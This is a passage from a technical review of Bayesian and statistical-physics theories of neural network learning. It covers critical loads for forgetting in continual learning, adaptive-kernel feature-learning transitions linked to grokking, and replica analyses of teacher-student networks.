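As the length of a₂ increases, the labels become negligible in this expression, which approaches |Φâ|², where â is the direction of a₂. One way to keep the expression small is therefore to choose, regardless of the labels, the direction in which the hidden activities are already smallest, and cancel almost all the activity along it. Very large readout weights then magnify the tiny remainder to fit the labels. On new inputs the cancellation is imperfect, and the same large weights magnify the errors.

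The prior on the readout keeps Q₂ finite when Λ is finite. The penalty for larger weights is proportional to Q₂, while the extra penalty for fitting the labels by changing the hidden layer is proportional to Λ/Q₂. The sum of the two is smallest when Q₂ is proportional to √Λ. The network still performs task 1 because the change in activity lies along a₂, which is almost perpendicular to a₁ in this regime, so the change does not affect the old output.

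More data can restore generalisation by increasing the penalty on this solution. If the activities are independent with variance 1, random matrix theory gives the smallest possible |Φâ|² per example as (1 − 1/√α)², which is 0.03 at a load of 1.5 and 0.25 at a load of 4. A narrower network has the same effect because it has fewer directions available.

The network can instead reuse the direction it learned for task 1. Suppose the network is linear, its kernel matrix is a multiple of the identity, and the two tasks have the same inputs but opposite signs on 10% of the labels. At a load of 4, the best solution that reuses the old direction has an objective value of 0.22 per example, compared with 0.25 for the solution that ignores the labels. The two values become equal at a load of 2.44, and below this load no solution related to task 1 has a lower value than the one that ignores the labels.

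### Deriving the boundary from kernel matrices

Let K₁₁ and K₂₂ be the NNGP kernel matrices of the two training sets, and let K₁₂ and its transpose K₂₁ contain the kernel values between them. The boundary depends on four numbers:

s₁ = y₁ᵀ K₁₁⁻¹ y₁ / n

τ = Tr(K₁₁⁻¹ K₁₂ K₂₂⁻¹ K₂₁) / n

ρ = y₁ᵀ K₁₁⁻¹ K₁₂ K₂₂⁻¹ y₂ / (n √(s₁s₂))

ν = y₁ᵀ K₁₁⁻¹ K₁₂ K₂₂⁻¹ K₂₁ K₁₁⁻¹ y₁ / (n s₁)

As before, s₁ measures the size of the task 1 labels relative to the size expected under the prior, and s₂ does the same for task 2. The readout size Q₁ satisfies the earlier equation for the rescaling factor, Q₁² + (α − 1)Q₁ − αs₁ = 0, because task 2 cannot influence the first stage.

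The second stage is harder because its normalising constant depends on the weights from the first. Shan and colleagues handle this with the replica method, using copies of the second-stage network that start from the same first-stage weights. Let q be the overlap between the readouts of two such copies, D = Q₂ − q, and m = a₁·a₂. If all the kernels for task 2 have the same shape and differ only in scale, the effective action in their supplement reduces, apart from constants, to

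S₂ = D + q − ln D − (q − m²/Q₁)/D + α ln h + (α/h)[q − τm²/Q₁ + e]

with h = D + q/Λ and e = s₂ − 2mρ√(s₁s₂)/Q₁ + νs₁m²/Q₁². The quantity e measures how much of task 2's labels remains after subtracting a multiple of task 1's rule.

Setting the derivatives of S₂ to zero gives the boundary in three steps, starting from the regime where q grows as √Λ and D shrinks as 1/√Λ.

1. The largest terms in the derivative with respect to D give q/D² = αq/h², so h = √α D. Since h cannot be smaller than D, this regime requires a load above 1.
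2. The derivative with respect to m gives mX = ρ√(s₁s₂), where X = 1/√α − τ + νs₁/Q₁.
3. Combining the derivatives with respect to q and D gives qD = √α s₂ [1 − ρ²s₁/(Q₁X)].

Both q and D must be positive, so the regime ends when the bracket in step 3 reaches zero. This gives the boundary

1/√α_c = τ + (s₁/Q₁)(ρ² − ν)

The scale s₂ of task 2's labels cancels. If task 1's labels have the size that the prior expects, s₁ = 1 and therefore Q₁ = 1. The boundary simplifies to

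α_c = 1/γ², with γ = τ + ρ² − ν

If γ is zero or negative, the network stays in the failing regime no matter how high the load is. The supplement's equation for m has two reversed signs, and its formula for the general boundary multiplies by s₂ when it should divide, but the simplified formula is correct.

### What the similarity measure contains

The three terms of γ have a geometric interpretation. Each training set spans a subspace of the hidden feature space. Each task also has a rule vector, the smallest readout that fits its labels with the hidden weights fixed at random values.

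- τ measures the overlap between the two subspaces. It ignores the labels and equals 1 when the inputs are the same.
- ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two rule vectors.
- ν is the fraction of task 1's squared rule vector that lies in task 2's subspace.

Task 2's rule vector lies in its own subspace, so ρ² cannot exceed ν, and γ cannot exceed τ. If the inputs are identical, τ = ν = 1 and γ = ρ². In the example with 10% of labels reversed, ρ = 0.8, γ = 0.64 and α_c = 2.44. This value of α_c agrees with the load at which the two costs became equal.

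The main text of the 2025 version has ρ in place of ρ², as does the journal version, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026). The square is correct because task 2 has its own readout. Reversing all of task 2's labels only reverses the sign of a₂, which leaves the prior and the penalty unchanged, so it cannot move the boundary. For identical inputs with opposite labels, the formula without the square gives γ = −1 and predicts failure at every load above 1, whereas the correct value is γ = 1. In the 10% example, omitting the square would lower the predicted critical load from 2.44 to 1.56.

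Opposite labels cause conflict when both tasks share a single readout. Shan and colleagues analysed that case at infinite width and found that forgetting depends on whether the tasks use the same relevant features with different rules. The overall overlap of the inputs, τ, had no effect on forgetting.

A high γ does not guarantee useful predictions above the boundary. Solving the same equations there, with s₁ = s₂ = 1, gives

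Q₂ = γ(αγ − 1) / [ρ²(αγ² − 1)]

Suppose the tasks share most of their inputs but few of those that matter for the labels, so that τ = 0.9 and ν = ρ = 0.1. Then γ = 0.81 and the critical load is 1.5. At a load of 2, Q₂ is still about 160, compared with 1 for identical tasks. The test error is finite but may be very large.

### A continuous transition in a double limit

In the equations of Shan and colleagues, the cosine of the angle between the readouts a₁ and a₂ is zero below α_c and grows continuously from zero above it. The transition is therefore second-order, with no competing metastable solution, although they describe the change as abrupt.

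In the example with 10% of labels reversed, Q₂ falls from 25 at a load of 2.5 to 4.0 at 3 and 2.4 at 4. The training error on task 1, as a fraction of the mean squared label, is 0.36(1 − α_c/α), which rises from zero at the boundary to 0.07 at a load of 3 and 0.14 at a load of 4.

The transition is sharp only if both the network and the penalty Λ become infinitely large. At finite Λ, Q₂ is finite on both sides of the boundary. Increasing n and N at a fixed penalty may therefore produce only a crossover, which becomes steeper as Λ increases.

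### What the formula assumes

The formula α_c = 1/γ² rests on several approximations besides the limits already described:

- The projections of the hidden activities are Gaussian, as in the derivation of the rescaled kernel.
- All the copies in the replica calculation are interchangeable.
- The kernels for task 2 differ only in scale. This is exact for linear networks and heuristic for ReLU networks.
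- The labels of task 1 have s₁ = 1.

The last condition is easy to check and can greatly affect the critical load. If the labels in the 10% example are larger, so that s₁ = 4, solving the general equation with the matching Q₁ gives a critical load of 4.2 instead of 2.4. Rescaling task 1's labels or the readout prior so that s₁ = 1 avoids this complication.

### Predicted boundaries and numerical tests

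The table lists published examples. Except for the synthetic tasks, the critical loads are the values Shan and colleagues report. These values can differ slightly from 1/γ² because they print γ to only two decimal places. The last column converts each critical load into the range of widths that would fail with n = 2,000.

| Pair of tasks | γ | Critical load | Widths in the failing regime |
|---|---|---|---|
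| Synthetic image task, 88% of images shared | 0.84 | 1.42 | 1,410 to 2,000 |
| Synthetic image task, 58% of images shared | 0.52 | 3.70 | 540 to 2,000 |
| MNIST, 5% of pixels permuted | 0.81 | 1.51 | 1,320 to 2,000 |
| MNIST, 15% of pixels permuted | 0.56 | 3.19 | 630 to 2,000 |
| MNIST, 10% split between digit classes | 0.81 | 1.54 | 1,300 to 2,000 |
| MNIST, 25% split between digit classes | 0.57 | 3.03 | 660 to 2,000 |

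The synthetic tasks use greyscale images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. A tenth of the images have random labels of +1 or −1, and the rest have label 0. Shan and colleagues varied the fractions of images and of labelled images that the tasks share, and the probability of a reversed label.

Treating the kernel matrix as a multiple of the identity gives a rough estimate of γ. Then τ is the fraction of shared images, ν is the fraction of shared labelled images, and ρ is ν(1 − 2p), where p is the probability that a label is reversed. In both synthetic examples ν = 1, with p = 0 in the first and p = 0.005 in the second. The estimates of γ are 0.88 and 0.56, close to the published values of 0.84 and 0.52. With so few reversed labels, these two examples cannot distinguish ρ from ρ².

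In the permuted task, the second training set contains the same images as the first with some of the pixels shuffled. The split task uses two pairs of digits. At a 0% split, the two datasets are identical, and at 100% each contains only one pair.

Shan and colleagues measured forgetting as the mean squared error on task 1's training data after both stages, divided by the mean squared label. For task 2, they divided the test error by the error of a network that had learned task 2 alone, so a value of 1 means no interference. The MNIST tasks used ordinary test images. The synthetic tasks had random labels, with no rule to generalise, so their "test" inputs were training images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. The divergence in the synthetic tasks shows sensitivity to small changes in the input.

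For many versions of the synthetic task, the load at which forgetting changed fastest lay on the curve 1/γ². The forgetting curves came from solving the full theory numerically, so this agreement supports the assumption that the kernels differ only in scale, but does not test whether the theory describes trained networks.

The researchers tested the predicted boundary on networks trained with gradient descent. They trained each network on 600 examples of task 1 until the training error was close to zero, then on task 2 with a penalty on changes to the hidden weights, and averaged the results over ten initialisations. With one hidden layer, all three regimes appeared on both permuted and split MNIST, and the predicted boundary matched the simulations. Networks with two hidden layers had the same regimes, but the failing regime extended slightly past the one-layer boundary. These networks used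 a finite penalty and no weight decay on the new readout, so the result does not depend on sampling the exact two-stage posterior.

### How a moderate penalty removes the failure

The failure comes from requiring the hidden layer to change as little as possible. Shan and colleagues reduced Λ, the strength of the penalty on this change, for fully permuted and fully split MNIST at a load of 3, well inside the failing regime. As Λ decreased, forgetting of task 1 increased and the test error on task 2 fell. At an intermediate Λ, the test errors on both tasks were close to those of networks trained on each task alone.

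The learned activity in the hidden layer explains this result. With a very strong penalty, inputs from the same class had similar activity only in task 1, while at the best penalty they did in both tasks.

Varying the penalty Λ is therefore a useful way to test a suspected transition of this kind. If the theory applies, reducing Λ should shrink the readout weights and the test error together. Because Q₂ scales as √Λ in the failing regime, a hundredfold reduction in a strong penalty should make Q₂ about ten times smaller.

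Widening the network until the load is well below 1 also avoids the failure, and it preserves performance on task 1. Another remedy is to train on a mixture of the two tasks before moving to task 2 alone. In the theory, one such intermediate dataset lowered the critical load, and it helped most when the tasks were dissimilar. In gradient-trained networks, adding up to three intermediate datasets lowered the critical load further.

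Sharing a single readout can also help with task 2. In gradient-trained networks on fully split MNIST, the test error on task 2 stayed close to its single-task value with a shared readout, but rose strongly with load when the readouts were separate. However, separate readouts always gave lower test error on task 1.

### Other theories of transfer learning

Transfer learning also trains a network on one task and then another, but it aims only for good performance on the second. Ingrosso and colleagues developed a similar Bayesian theory of transfer learning in 2024. According to Shan and colleagues, that theory focuses on loads below 1 and finite penalties, so it does not cover the transition at α_c.

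Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, studied gradient training under mean-field scaling, where hidden features change even at infinite width. Their simplest model is a linear network that learns task 1 from unlimited data. This strengthens the kernel by a factor of 1 + χ along the direction of task 1's rule. Only the readout then learns task 2, from n = rd noise-free examples with r < 1. If the two rules have overlap ρ, their formula for the test error simplifies to

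E = (1 − r)[1 − ρ²(1 − 1/(1 + χr)²)]

Without the first task, the error would be 1 − r. At r = 0.5, ρ² = 0.64 and χ = 4, the first task reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.22. The error again depends on the square of the overlap, so a first task with the opposite rule helps as much as one with the same rule. The error varies smoothly with r, ρ and χ, so this model has no transition between success and failure.

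Transfer can still hurt performance if task 1 has little data. The hidden features then fit chance patterns in the first training set, and Lauditi and colleagues found that the network could perform worse on task 2 than one trained from scratch. Letting the hidden layer keep learning during task 2 often helped. Failure in the two-stage posterior has a different cause, since it occurs between a load of 1 and α_c even when the features from task 1 are useful.

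With more than two tasks, their order also matters. In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) used a linear teacher-student model to relate performance to task similarity and order. They recommend starting with the least representative task, ending with the most typical, and making neighbouring tasks dissimilar. Unlike reordering separate tasks, the intermediate datasets that help the two-readout network let it revisit task 1, because they mix examples from both tasks. This difference may explain why their benefit seems to conflict with these recommendations.

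## When the kernel adapts to the data: abrupt transitions in noise and sample size

A network that learns a single task can also cross a boundary because its hidden units change. With enough data or a small enough ridge, some units align with the structure of the target, and the kernel computed from them suits the task much better than the NNGP kernel does. Rubin and colleagues used this effect to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later, and abruptly, begins to generalise. Their equilibrium theory predicts which state is most probable under the posterior at a given ridge, width and sample size, but not how long training takes to reach it.

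### The adaptive-kernel equations

For fixed hidden weights, the labels have log-probability −½ yᵀ(K_E + λI)⁻¹y plus a log-determinant term. Each hidden unit adds (σₐ²/N)φφᵀ to the empirical kernel K_E, where φ lists the unit's activations on the training inputs.

Now single out one unit and replace the contributions of all the others with their average, K. One unit's share of the kernel is small, so a first-order expansion is enough. It shows that the unit raises the log-probability of the labels by (σₐ²/2N)(t·φ)², where t = (K + λI)⁻¹y. The log-determinant changes too, but under mean-field scaling its change is negligible in comparison. Adding the prior gives a closed set of equations:

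p(w) ∝ exp[−S(w)], with S(w) = d|w|²/(2σₕ²) − (σₐ²/2N) [Σⱼ tⱼ φ(w·xⱼ)]²

K(x, x′) = σₐ² ⟨φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)⟩, averaged over p(w)

t = (K + λI)⁻¹ y = (y − f̄)/λ

Here f̄ is the posterior mean on the training inputs, so t is the remaining error divided by the ridge. A hidden unit becomes more probable if its activity correlates with this error. Such units strengthen the kernel in the direction of the error, which reduces the error and weakens this effect on every unit. If the effect is negligible from the start, p(w) is the prior and K is the NNGP kernel.

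For real datasets and deeper networks, one can solve similar equations numerically. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) writes them as a min-max problem over n × n kernel matrices, in the limit of infinite width at fixed n. On two classes of CIFAR-10 with 300 examples, the adaptive kernel's predictions closely matched those of a sampled network with 5,000 hidden units. The algorithm starts from the NNGP kernel, so past a first-order transition it could settle in a metastable solution. Running it again from a kernel already aligned with the labels would reveal this.

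### A cubic teacher

Rubin and colleagues worked out the equations for erf units, Gaussian inputs and a teacher that depends on one direction w* of length 1. With z = w*·x, the target is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with ε = −0.3

The labels are exact, so the only noise is that of Langevin training (the ridge λ, written σ² in their notation).

They also make a continuum approximation, which replaces the sum over training examples with n times an average over all inputs. The remaining error then has only two components, bz + c(z³ − 3z). Before any learning, b = 1 and c = ε. When d is large, the only hidden-weight component that matters is q = w·w*, the unit's overlap with the teacher. Its distribution is exp[−S(q)], with

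S(q)/d = q²/(2σₕ²) − (2u/π)(q²/D)(b − 2cq²/D)², where D = 1 + 2σₕ² + 2q²

u = n²σₐ²/(λ²dN)

The input dimension d acts as the system size. The first term penalises moving a weight away from zero. The second term favours reducing the error, and u sets its strength.

Minima away from q = 0 can appear because c is negative. An erf unit aligned with the teacher has a negative cubic part, as the target does, so the last bracket grows with q. The unit reduces only the linear part of the error when its overlap is small, but reduces both the linear and cubic parts when its overlap is large. At small u, the only minimum is at q = 0. As u increases, two more appear, at positive and negative q, and eventually become as deep as the first. With a cubic term of the opposite sign, ε = +0.3, the bracket shrinks at first, and u must be at least 236 for the minima to be equally deep.

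### Recovering the critical ridge

Rubin and colleagues give a critical value of u ≈ 30.2 for ε = −0.3. Their main experiment used n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700, σₕ² = 0.5 and σₐ² = 8/N = 0.0114. Solving the definition of u for the ridge gives

λ_c = n √(σₐ²/(30.2 dN)) = 3,000 × 0.0000600 = 0.18

This agrees with the ridge near which they observed the transition.

One can also derive the critical value itself. For σₕ² = 0.5 and large d, let p = q²/(1 + q²). Around q = 0, the distribution of q is Gaussian with a variance 1/(1 − ub²/π) times that of the prior. Inserting this variance into the kernel gives the first condition below. The second requires the new minima to be as deep as the one at zero, while the cubic part is still unlearned:

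b = 1/[1 + A/(1 − ub²/π)], with A = nσₐ²/(πλd)

π/u = the maximum over p of (1 − p)(b − εp)²

Solving these gives u = 30.7 and λ = 0.179, close to the published numbers. The calculation in the paper's appendix contains two slips. The linear entry of the kernel has a factor of 2 where the appendix's integral gives 4, and the equation for b and c is missing a factor of λ/n. Using 2 instead of 4 would give a critical u of about 23.

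The table follows the solution as the ridge decreases.

| Ridge λ | u | Unlearned linear part b | Variance of q around zero, relative to the prior | Minima away from q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10.9 | 0.47 | 4.6 | None |
| 0.25 | 15.7 | 0.40 | 5.1 | None |
| 0.20 | 24.5 | 0.33 | 5.7 | None |
| 0.179 | 30.7 | 0.29 | 6.0 | Equally deep, at q = ±0.72 |
| 0.15 | 43.5 | 0.23 | 4.2 | Equally deep, with about 1.5% of units in them |

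The kernel adapts well before the transition. At λ = 0.179, the NNGP kernel would leave 71% of the linear part unlearned, while the adaptive kernel leaves 29%. This earlier adaptation is gradual, and the distribution of weights stays Gaussian.

In the continuum approximation, the equations depend on n and λ only through n/λ. The transition therefore occurs at a fixed ratio, here about 16,700, and the critical ridge λ grows in proportion to n. Doubling the data to 6,000 examples raises the critical ridge from 0.18 to 0.36. The critical u is less general because it depends on ε, σₕ² and the ratio σₐ²N/d.

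### Why a mixed phase follows

Past the transition, the units cannot all move to the new minima. If they did, the kernel would become so strong along the teacher's direction that the error would almost vanish. With so little error left to favour alignment, the minimum at zero would be the deepest. The units cannot all stay at zero either, because the error would then be large enough to make the new minima deeper. In the consistent solution, just enough units align to keep the minima equally deep. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to a vapour in which droplets form as the volume shrinks, with each droplet relieving the pressure that would create more.

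The required fraction is small. A heuristic extension of the equations slightly past the transition gives about 11 aligned units out of 700 at λ = 0.15, and these units have learned only about 6% of the cubic part. The fraction grows as the ridge shrinks further, until only the aligned minima matter.

The network's output therefore has a kink at the transition but does not jump. A histogram of q across hidden units can reveal the separate states of individual units, which a plot of test error against the ridge cannot.

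### The 200-network experiment

To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks with Langevin dynamics for 360,000 epochs, at least four on each of 50 datasets. Each network had 700 hidden units, which gave 140,000 samples of q in total. They repeated the experiment at one eighth, one half and twice the original n and N, scaling d as √N and σₐ² as 1/√N to keep the critical ridge the same.

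The negative logarithm of the histogram approached the predicted S(q) as the networks grew, including for rare values of q. Larger networks also began learning the cubic component more sharply, at a ridge of about 0.18. However, the ridges tested were 0.05 apart, so the data only place the transition between 0.15 and 0.20. The scaling was designed to keep the critical ridge constant, so the experiment did not test the prediction that the critical ridge is proportional to n.

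The transition is also far from sharp at these sizes. In the large-d equations, the barrier between the minima is about 0.010d, which is 1.6 at d = 150 and 2.2 in the largest networks. The probability density at the top of the barrier is 20% of its value at the minima in the first case and 11% in the second. Units can cross such barriers easily, which helps the sampler reach equilibrium but blurs the transition.

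Rubin and colleagues compare their 3,000 examples with the roughly 500,000 that the NNGP kernel would need to learn the cubic part. The larger number is about d³/6, the fixed-kernel threshold for cubic functions. The adaptive kernel uses the linear part to find the teacher's direction and then favours cubic functions of that direction. Ringel and colleagues call this assisted learning.

The comparison mixes two criteria, because at 3,000 examples the network has only begun to learn the cubic part. For the NNGP kernel, 500,000 examples would be enough only with a very small ridge. At λ = 0.18, it would need hundreds of millions because its cubic eigenvalues are so small. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that adaptation reduces the required sample size from order d³ to order d, but their equations establish this only for n/λ. A proof would also have to show that the ridge need not grow with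 d.

### What the continuum approximation removes

For a fixed kernel, the continuum approximation amounts to setting the effective ridge κ equal to λ, which makes the error on training labels equal to the error on new ones. This removes the interpolation peak. It also removes overfitting when the labels are exact, because a smaller ridge then always lowers the test error. The theory therefore locates the onset of feature learning, and can locate the end of overfitting only if the two coincide, which requires separate evidence.

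The approximation is accurate in the main experiment. The prior variance of the output is only σₐ²/3 = 0.0038, so κ exceeds λ by at most about 2% for the NNGP kernel. But this also means there was almost no gap between training and test error to explain.

Rubin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with n = 600, λ = 0.05 and a stronger cubic term, ε = −1.2. They kept σₐ² at 0.011 and varied the width. S(q) had minima away from zero at N = 700 and N = 1,400, but not at N = 2,800. Solving the two conditions above for this case gives a critical u of 4.2 and a critical width of about 2,500. So the continuum equations put the transition in the right range even when a generalisation gap exists, although the experiment only shows that it lies between N = 1,400 and N = 2,800.

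At N = 700, the test loss also dropped sharply during training after a long plateau, as in grokking. This supports the link between the equilibrium transition and delayed generalisation, but does not show that both occur at the same boundary.

### Modular addition

The second model learns to add two numbers modulo a prime P, a standard task for studying grokking. It has squared activations, and its training set contains all P² sums. An NNGP kernel treats (P − 1)² functions of the two numbers alike, so it needs about P² examples to learn the task, the entire addition table.

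The symmetries of the task make the error proportional to the target, with a factor a that falls from 1 as the network learns. They also allow a decomposition of each unit's weights into Fourier modes, one for each frequency. Let Φ be the squared size of a mode, which is the same for both input numbers at the minima. Then

S/P = Φ − ua²Φ² + γΦ³/3, with u = 2σₐ²P²/(Nλ²)

The last term comes from a weight decay of sixth order in the weights that Rubin and colleagues added. It keeps the modes independent. Without this term, S would fall indefinitely as Φ grows, and the equation would have no stable solution.

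For large P, the minimum at nonzero Φ becomes as deep as the one at zero when ua² = √(4γ/3), and it is then at Φ = √(3/γ). The mixed phase begins when this happens at a = 1. It ends when every unit has reached the new minimum, after the ridge λ has fallen by a further 3σₐ²/γ. With P = 401, N = 1,000, σₐ² = 0.000002 and γ = 0.0001, these conditions put the mixed phase between λ = 0.236 and λ = 0.176.

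Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically at P = 401 and placed the mixed phase between 0.227 and 0.175. The ends differ slightly because in their definition the phase begins once the two minima are close enough in depth for both to hold an appreciable share of the probability. Over this range, a falls from 1 to about 0.7.

These numbers do not predict where an ordinary network would start to generalise, because the critical ridge depends on γ, the strength of the artificial term. The critical ridge is proportional to γ^(−1/4), so dividing γ by 16 doubles it. A more natural sixth-order penalty, with a further approximation, gave qualitatively similar behaviour. The aligned weights are also cosines, like those Andrey Gromov found in trained networks in 2023. The training set contains every possible sum, which leaves no unseen examples, so the model's link to generalisation is again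 indirect.

### When adaptation is gradual

An adaptive kernel does not have to produce a transition. Ringel and colleagues analysed a linear convolutional network that applies C filters to separate patches of the input, each with S components. Let m be the number of patches, χ the mean-field scaling factor and c the variance of a filter's weight along the teacher's direction. Under the prior, c is 1/S. After training, it satisfies

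1/c + (χ/(Cm))/(c/m + κ/n)² = S

Both terms on the left decrease as c grows, so the equation has only one solution, which changes smoothly with n. With S = 50, m = 10, C = 1,000 and χ = 100, c rises from 0.02 towards 0.15 as n increases. If S, m and C grow together at fixed χ, this amplification reduces the number of examples needed from order d to order d^(3/4).

The simpler rescaled kernel QK of Baglioni and colleagues is often enough for fully connected networks, so it should be a baseline for any claim about an adaptive kernel. The two approaches give the same predictor in a linear network under mean-field scaling.

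Ringel and colleagues explain when the rescaled kernel fails. It assumes that t·φ, the correlation between a unit's activity and the remaining error, is Gaussian when the weights follow the prior. This holds while the error is mostly linear in the input. Once the network has learned the linear part, only quadratic and higher terms remain, and their correlation with a unit's activity depends on powers of q. The Gaussian assumption then fails, and the cubic-teacher transition becomes possible.

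### Scaling arguments and input selection

Solving the equations for each new architecture is laborious. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate the required sample size from the prior alone. Let p₀ be the probability that a network drawn from the prior already has outputs well aligned with the target, and let k be the mean squared error of such random networks on the training set. For the posterior to favour good alignment, they show that n must be at least about

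(2λ/k) ln(1/p₀)

They then compare the ways a random network could achieve this alignment, such as amplifying a direction in every unit or specialising a few units, and keep the most probable one.

This argument explains the form of u for the cubic teacher. Specialising M units lowers the log prior by an amount proportional to Md. The readout weights needed to produce an output of order one from M units lower it by a further amount proportional to N/(σₐ²M). The total reduction is smallest when M is proportional to √(N/(σₐ²d)), where it is proportional to √(dN/σₐ²). The required n is λ times this, which is equivalent to requiring a fixed value of u. For the parameters of the main experiment, M is of order 25.

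The method predicts exponents but not constants, and it does not determine whether a transition is sharp. The bound also becomes trivial as the ridge goes to zero. The researchers conjecture that one should then use an effective ridge.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, keep the finite training set in their equations. Their main task is sparse parity, in which the label is the product of 4 of the 35 binary inputs. They divide the loss by the sample size n, so a fixed noise setting τ corresponds to a ridge λ = nτ², which keeps n/λ constant. A continuum theory would therefore predict no dependence on n, yet their sampled networks started to learn only above a critical sample size, between 100 and 1,000 examples in one series. In their theory, the transition breaks a symmetry and the unlearned solution becomes unstable, whereas in the cubic-teacher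 model that solution remains a minimum.

Göring and colleagues' simplest theory predicts the onset roughly but greatly underestimates how fast the test error falls afterwards. It gives every unit the same distribution, with equal prior variance for every input. In the sampled networks, only 9 of 512 units became strongly aligned, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs. They therefore extended the theory so that each input has its own learned prior variance. Relevant inputs then receive larger variances, which allow larger weights, and these increase the variances further.

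The corrected theory closely matched the learning curves and the boundary in the plane of n and τ. For unlimited data and a target that depends on k inputs, the critical τ² is of order 1/√(dk) in the simple theory and 1/√k in the corrected one, so irrelevant inputs do not delay learning in the corrected theory. This result assumes that the relevant inputs already have a slight advantage. The corrected theory also reproduced a region near τ = 0.05 where moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed, which the rule that the critical ridge is proportional to n does not predict.

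Other recent work finds abrupt onsets of feature learning outside these approximations. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) derives a discontinuous onset in networks with two hidden layers when n is proportional to the number of first-layer weights. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds a threshold in n/d for networks trained by gradient descent, with grokking just above it.

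### Attention

The same approach applies to attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a sequence. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token. This copying is the first step of an induction head, a circuit that language models use to continue patterns from earlier in a text.

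Integrating out the other weights gives a posterior over the attention matrix. The symmetry of the task reduces this to two order parameters, one for uniform attention to the whole sequence and one for attention to the previous token. The type of transition depends on how the layer turns scores into attention weights.

With softmax, which exponentiates the scores and normalises them, the transition is first-order. Concentrating attention on one of L tokens requires a score advantage that grows only as ln L, so the prior penalty grows as ln²L. Small departures from uniform attention incur a much larger penalty relative to their benefit, so the uniform solution remains a local minimum while a distant copying solution becomes equally deep. For sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five, the copying solution overtakes the uniform one near n = 300 training sequences, and the loss drops abruptly.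 The critical n grows roughly as L ln²L.

Linear attention, which uses the scores directly, first undergoes a second-order transition from no attention to uniform attention. The predicted value is near n = 23, although the paper's description of the experiments gives about 100. Copying then develops gradually around n = 320. This change is a crossover because the first transition has already broken the only exact symmetry.

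Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and networks sampled with Langevin dynamics both followed the predicted order parameters. For linear attention, the researchers reported only the Adam runs that reached the global minimum. With softmax, every run reached it, so metastability did not hide the transition. The theory assumes a very large model dimension and uses the continuum approximation, so it too predicts when useful structure appears, not when the gap between training and test error closes.

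Lavie and colleagues argue that the softmax transition, which is first-order, gives no warning, whereas fluctuations grow before a second-order transition. Some other first-order transitions do give warning. In the cubic-teacher model, the variance of the hidden weights along the teacher's direction reaches six times its prior value before any aligned minimum becomes dominant. Rubin and colleagues suggest monitoring outliers in such weight distributions as a sign that a network is close to grokking.

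## Mapping memorisation and generalisation when data match the number of weights

Most adaptive-kernel theories replace the training set with an average over all possible inputs, so they cannot distinguish a network that has learned the rule from one that has only fitted its examples. The replica method keeps the training set in the calculation. When the number of examples n is proportional to the number of hidden weights Nd, it describes these two outcomes as separate phases. The natural measure of data size is then the parameter ratio p = n/(Nd).

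Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, computed a phase diagram of this kind. Teacher and student both have N hidden units, and the teacher's labels are

y = (1/√N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ*·x/√d) + noise

after subtraction of the mean output. The inputs and the teacher's weights are standard Gaussian. The student knows the activation φ and has all its readout weights fixed at 1, like the teacher, so it learns only the hidden weights. Its posterior is proportional to exp(−L/λ), where L is half the summed squared error plus γ/2 times the sum of squared weights. Here λ is the ridge and γ the weight decay, and each hidden weight has prior variance λ/γ.

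### From a posterior over weights to six overlaps

The posterior's normalising constant Z adds up exp(−L/λ) over all weight settings. Its logarithm, averaged over datasets, determines the typical behaviour of the student. Averaging a logarithm is hard but averaging a power is easier, so the replica method starts from

⟨ln Z⟩ = limit of (⟨Zˢ⟩ − 1)/s as s → 0

The calculation then has four steps.

1. For a whole number s, Zˢ is the normalising constant of s copies of the student that share one training set.
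2. Because the inputs are Gaussian, the quantities w·x/√d for all the copies and the teacher are jointly Gaussian. Their covariances are the overlaps w·w′/d between weight vectors. After averaging, each example contributes the same factor, which depends only on these overlaps.
3. The number of weight settings with given overlaps grows exponentially with d, so for large d a single set of overlaps dominates.
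4. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues assume that the copies are interchangeable and that the hidden units are too. Every N × N overlap matrix then has one value on its diagonal and another, of order 1/N, everywhere else.

The three remaining matrices are m, which compares a student with the teacher; q, which compares two students sampled from the same posterior; and r, which compares a student with itself. Each has a diagonal part (m_d, q_d, r_d) and a part common to all entries (m_a/N, q_a/N, r_a/N), so the whole posterior reduces to six numbers.

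### Where the NNGP kernel enters

Let k(a, b, c) be the average of φ(u)φ(v) over Gaussian variables u and v with variances a and b and covariance c. This is the NNGP kernel function. Usually c measures the similarity of two inputs to the same random hidden unit, but here it measures the similarity of two weight vectors that receive the same random input. The function is the same in both cases because w·x is symmetric in w and x.

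For large N, the covariance between the student's and the teacher's outputs is

C = k(1, r_d, m_d) − k(1, r_d, 0) + m_a ⟨φ′(u)⟩⟨φ′(v)⟩

where u and v have variances 1 and r_d. As a check, a linear activation gives C = m_d + m_a. The squared error of a sampled student is the variance of the teacher's output minus 2C plus the variance of the student's output, with any label noise added.

The theory uses the kernel function from the infinite-width limit, but it is not kernel regression. With a fixed kernel, m_d is always zero because the hidden units do not depend on the labels.

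### A threshold one can compute by hand

The equations simplify when the student's prior and ridge match the teacher's weights and noise. Teacher and student are then statistically interchangeable, which gives m = q and r_d = 1. The linear part of the target contains only d unknown numbers, far fewer than n, so the student learns it exactly. One overlap q remains, and its posterior probability is proportional to exp[−Nd F(q)/2], with

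F(q) = p ln[λ + g(1) − g(q)] − q − ln(1 − q)

g(q) = k(1, 1, q) − k(1, 1, 0) − q⟨φ′(u)⟩²

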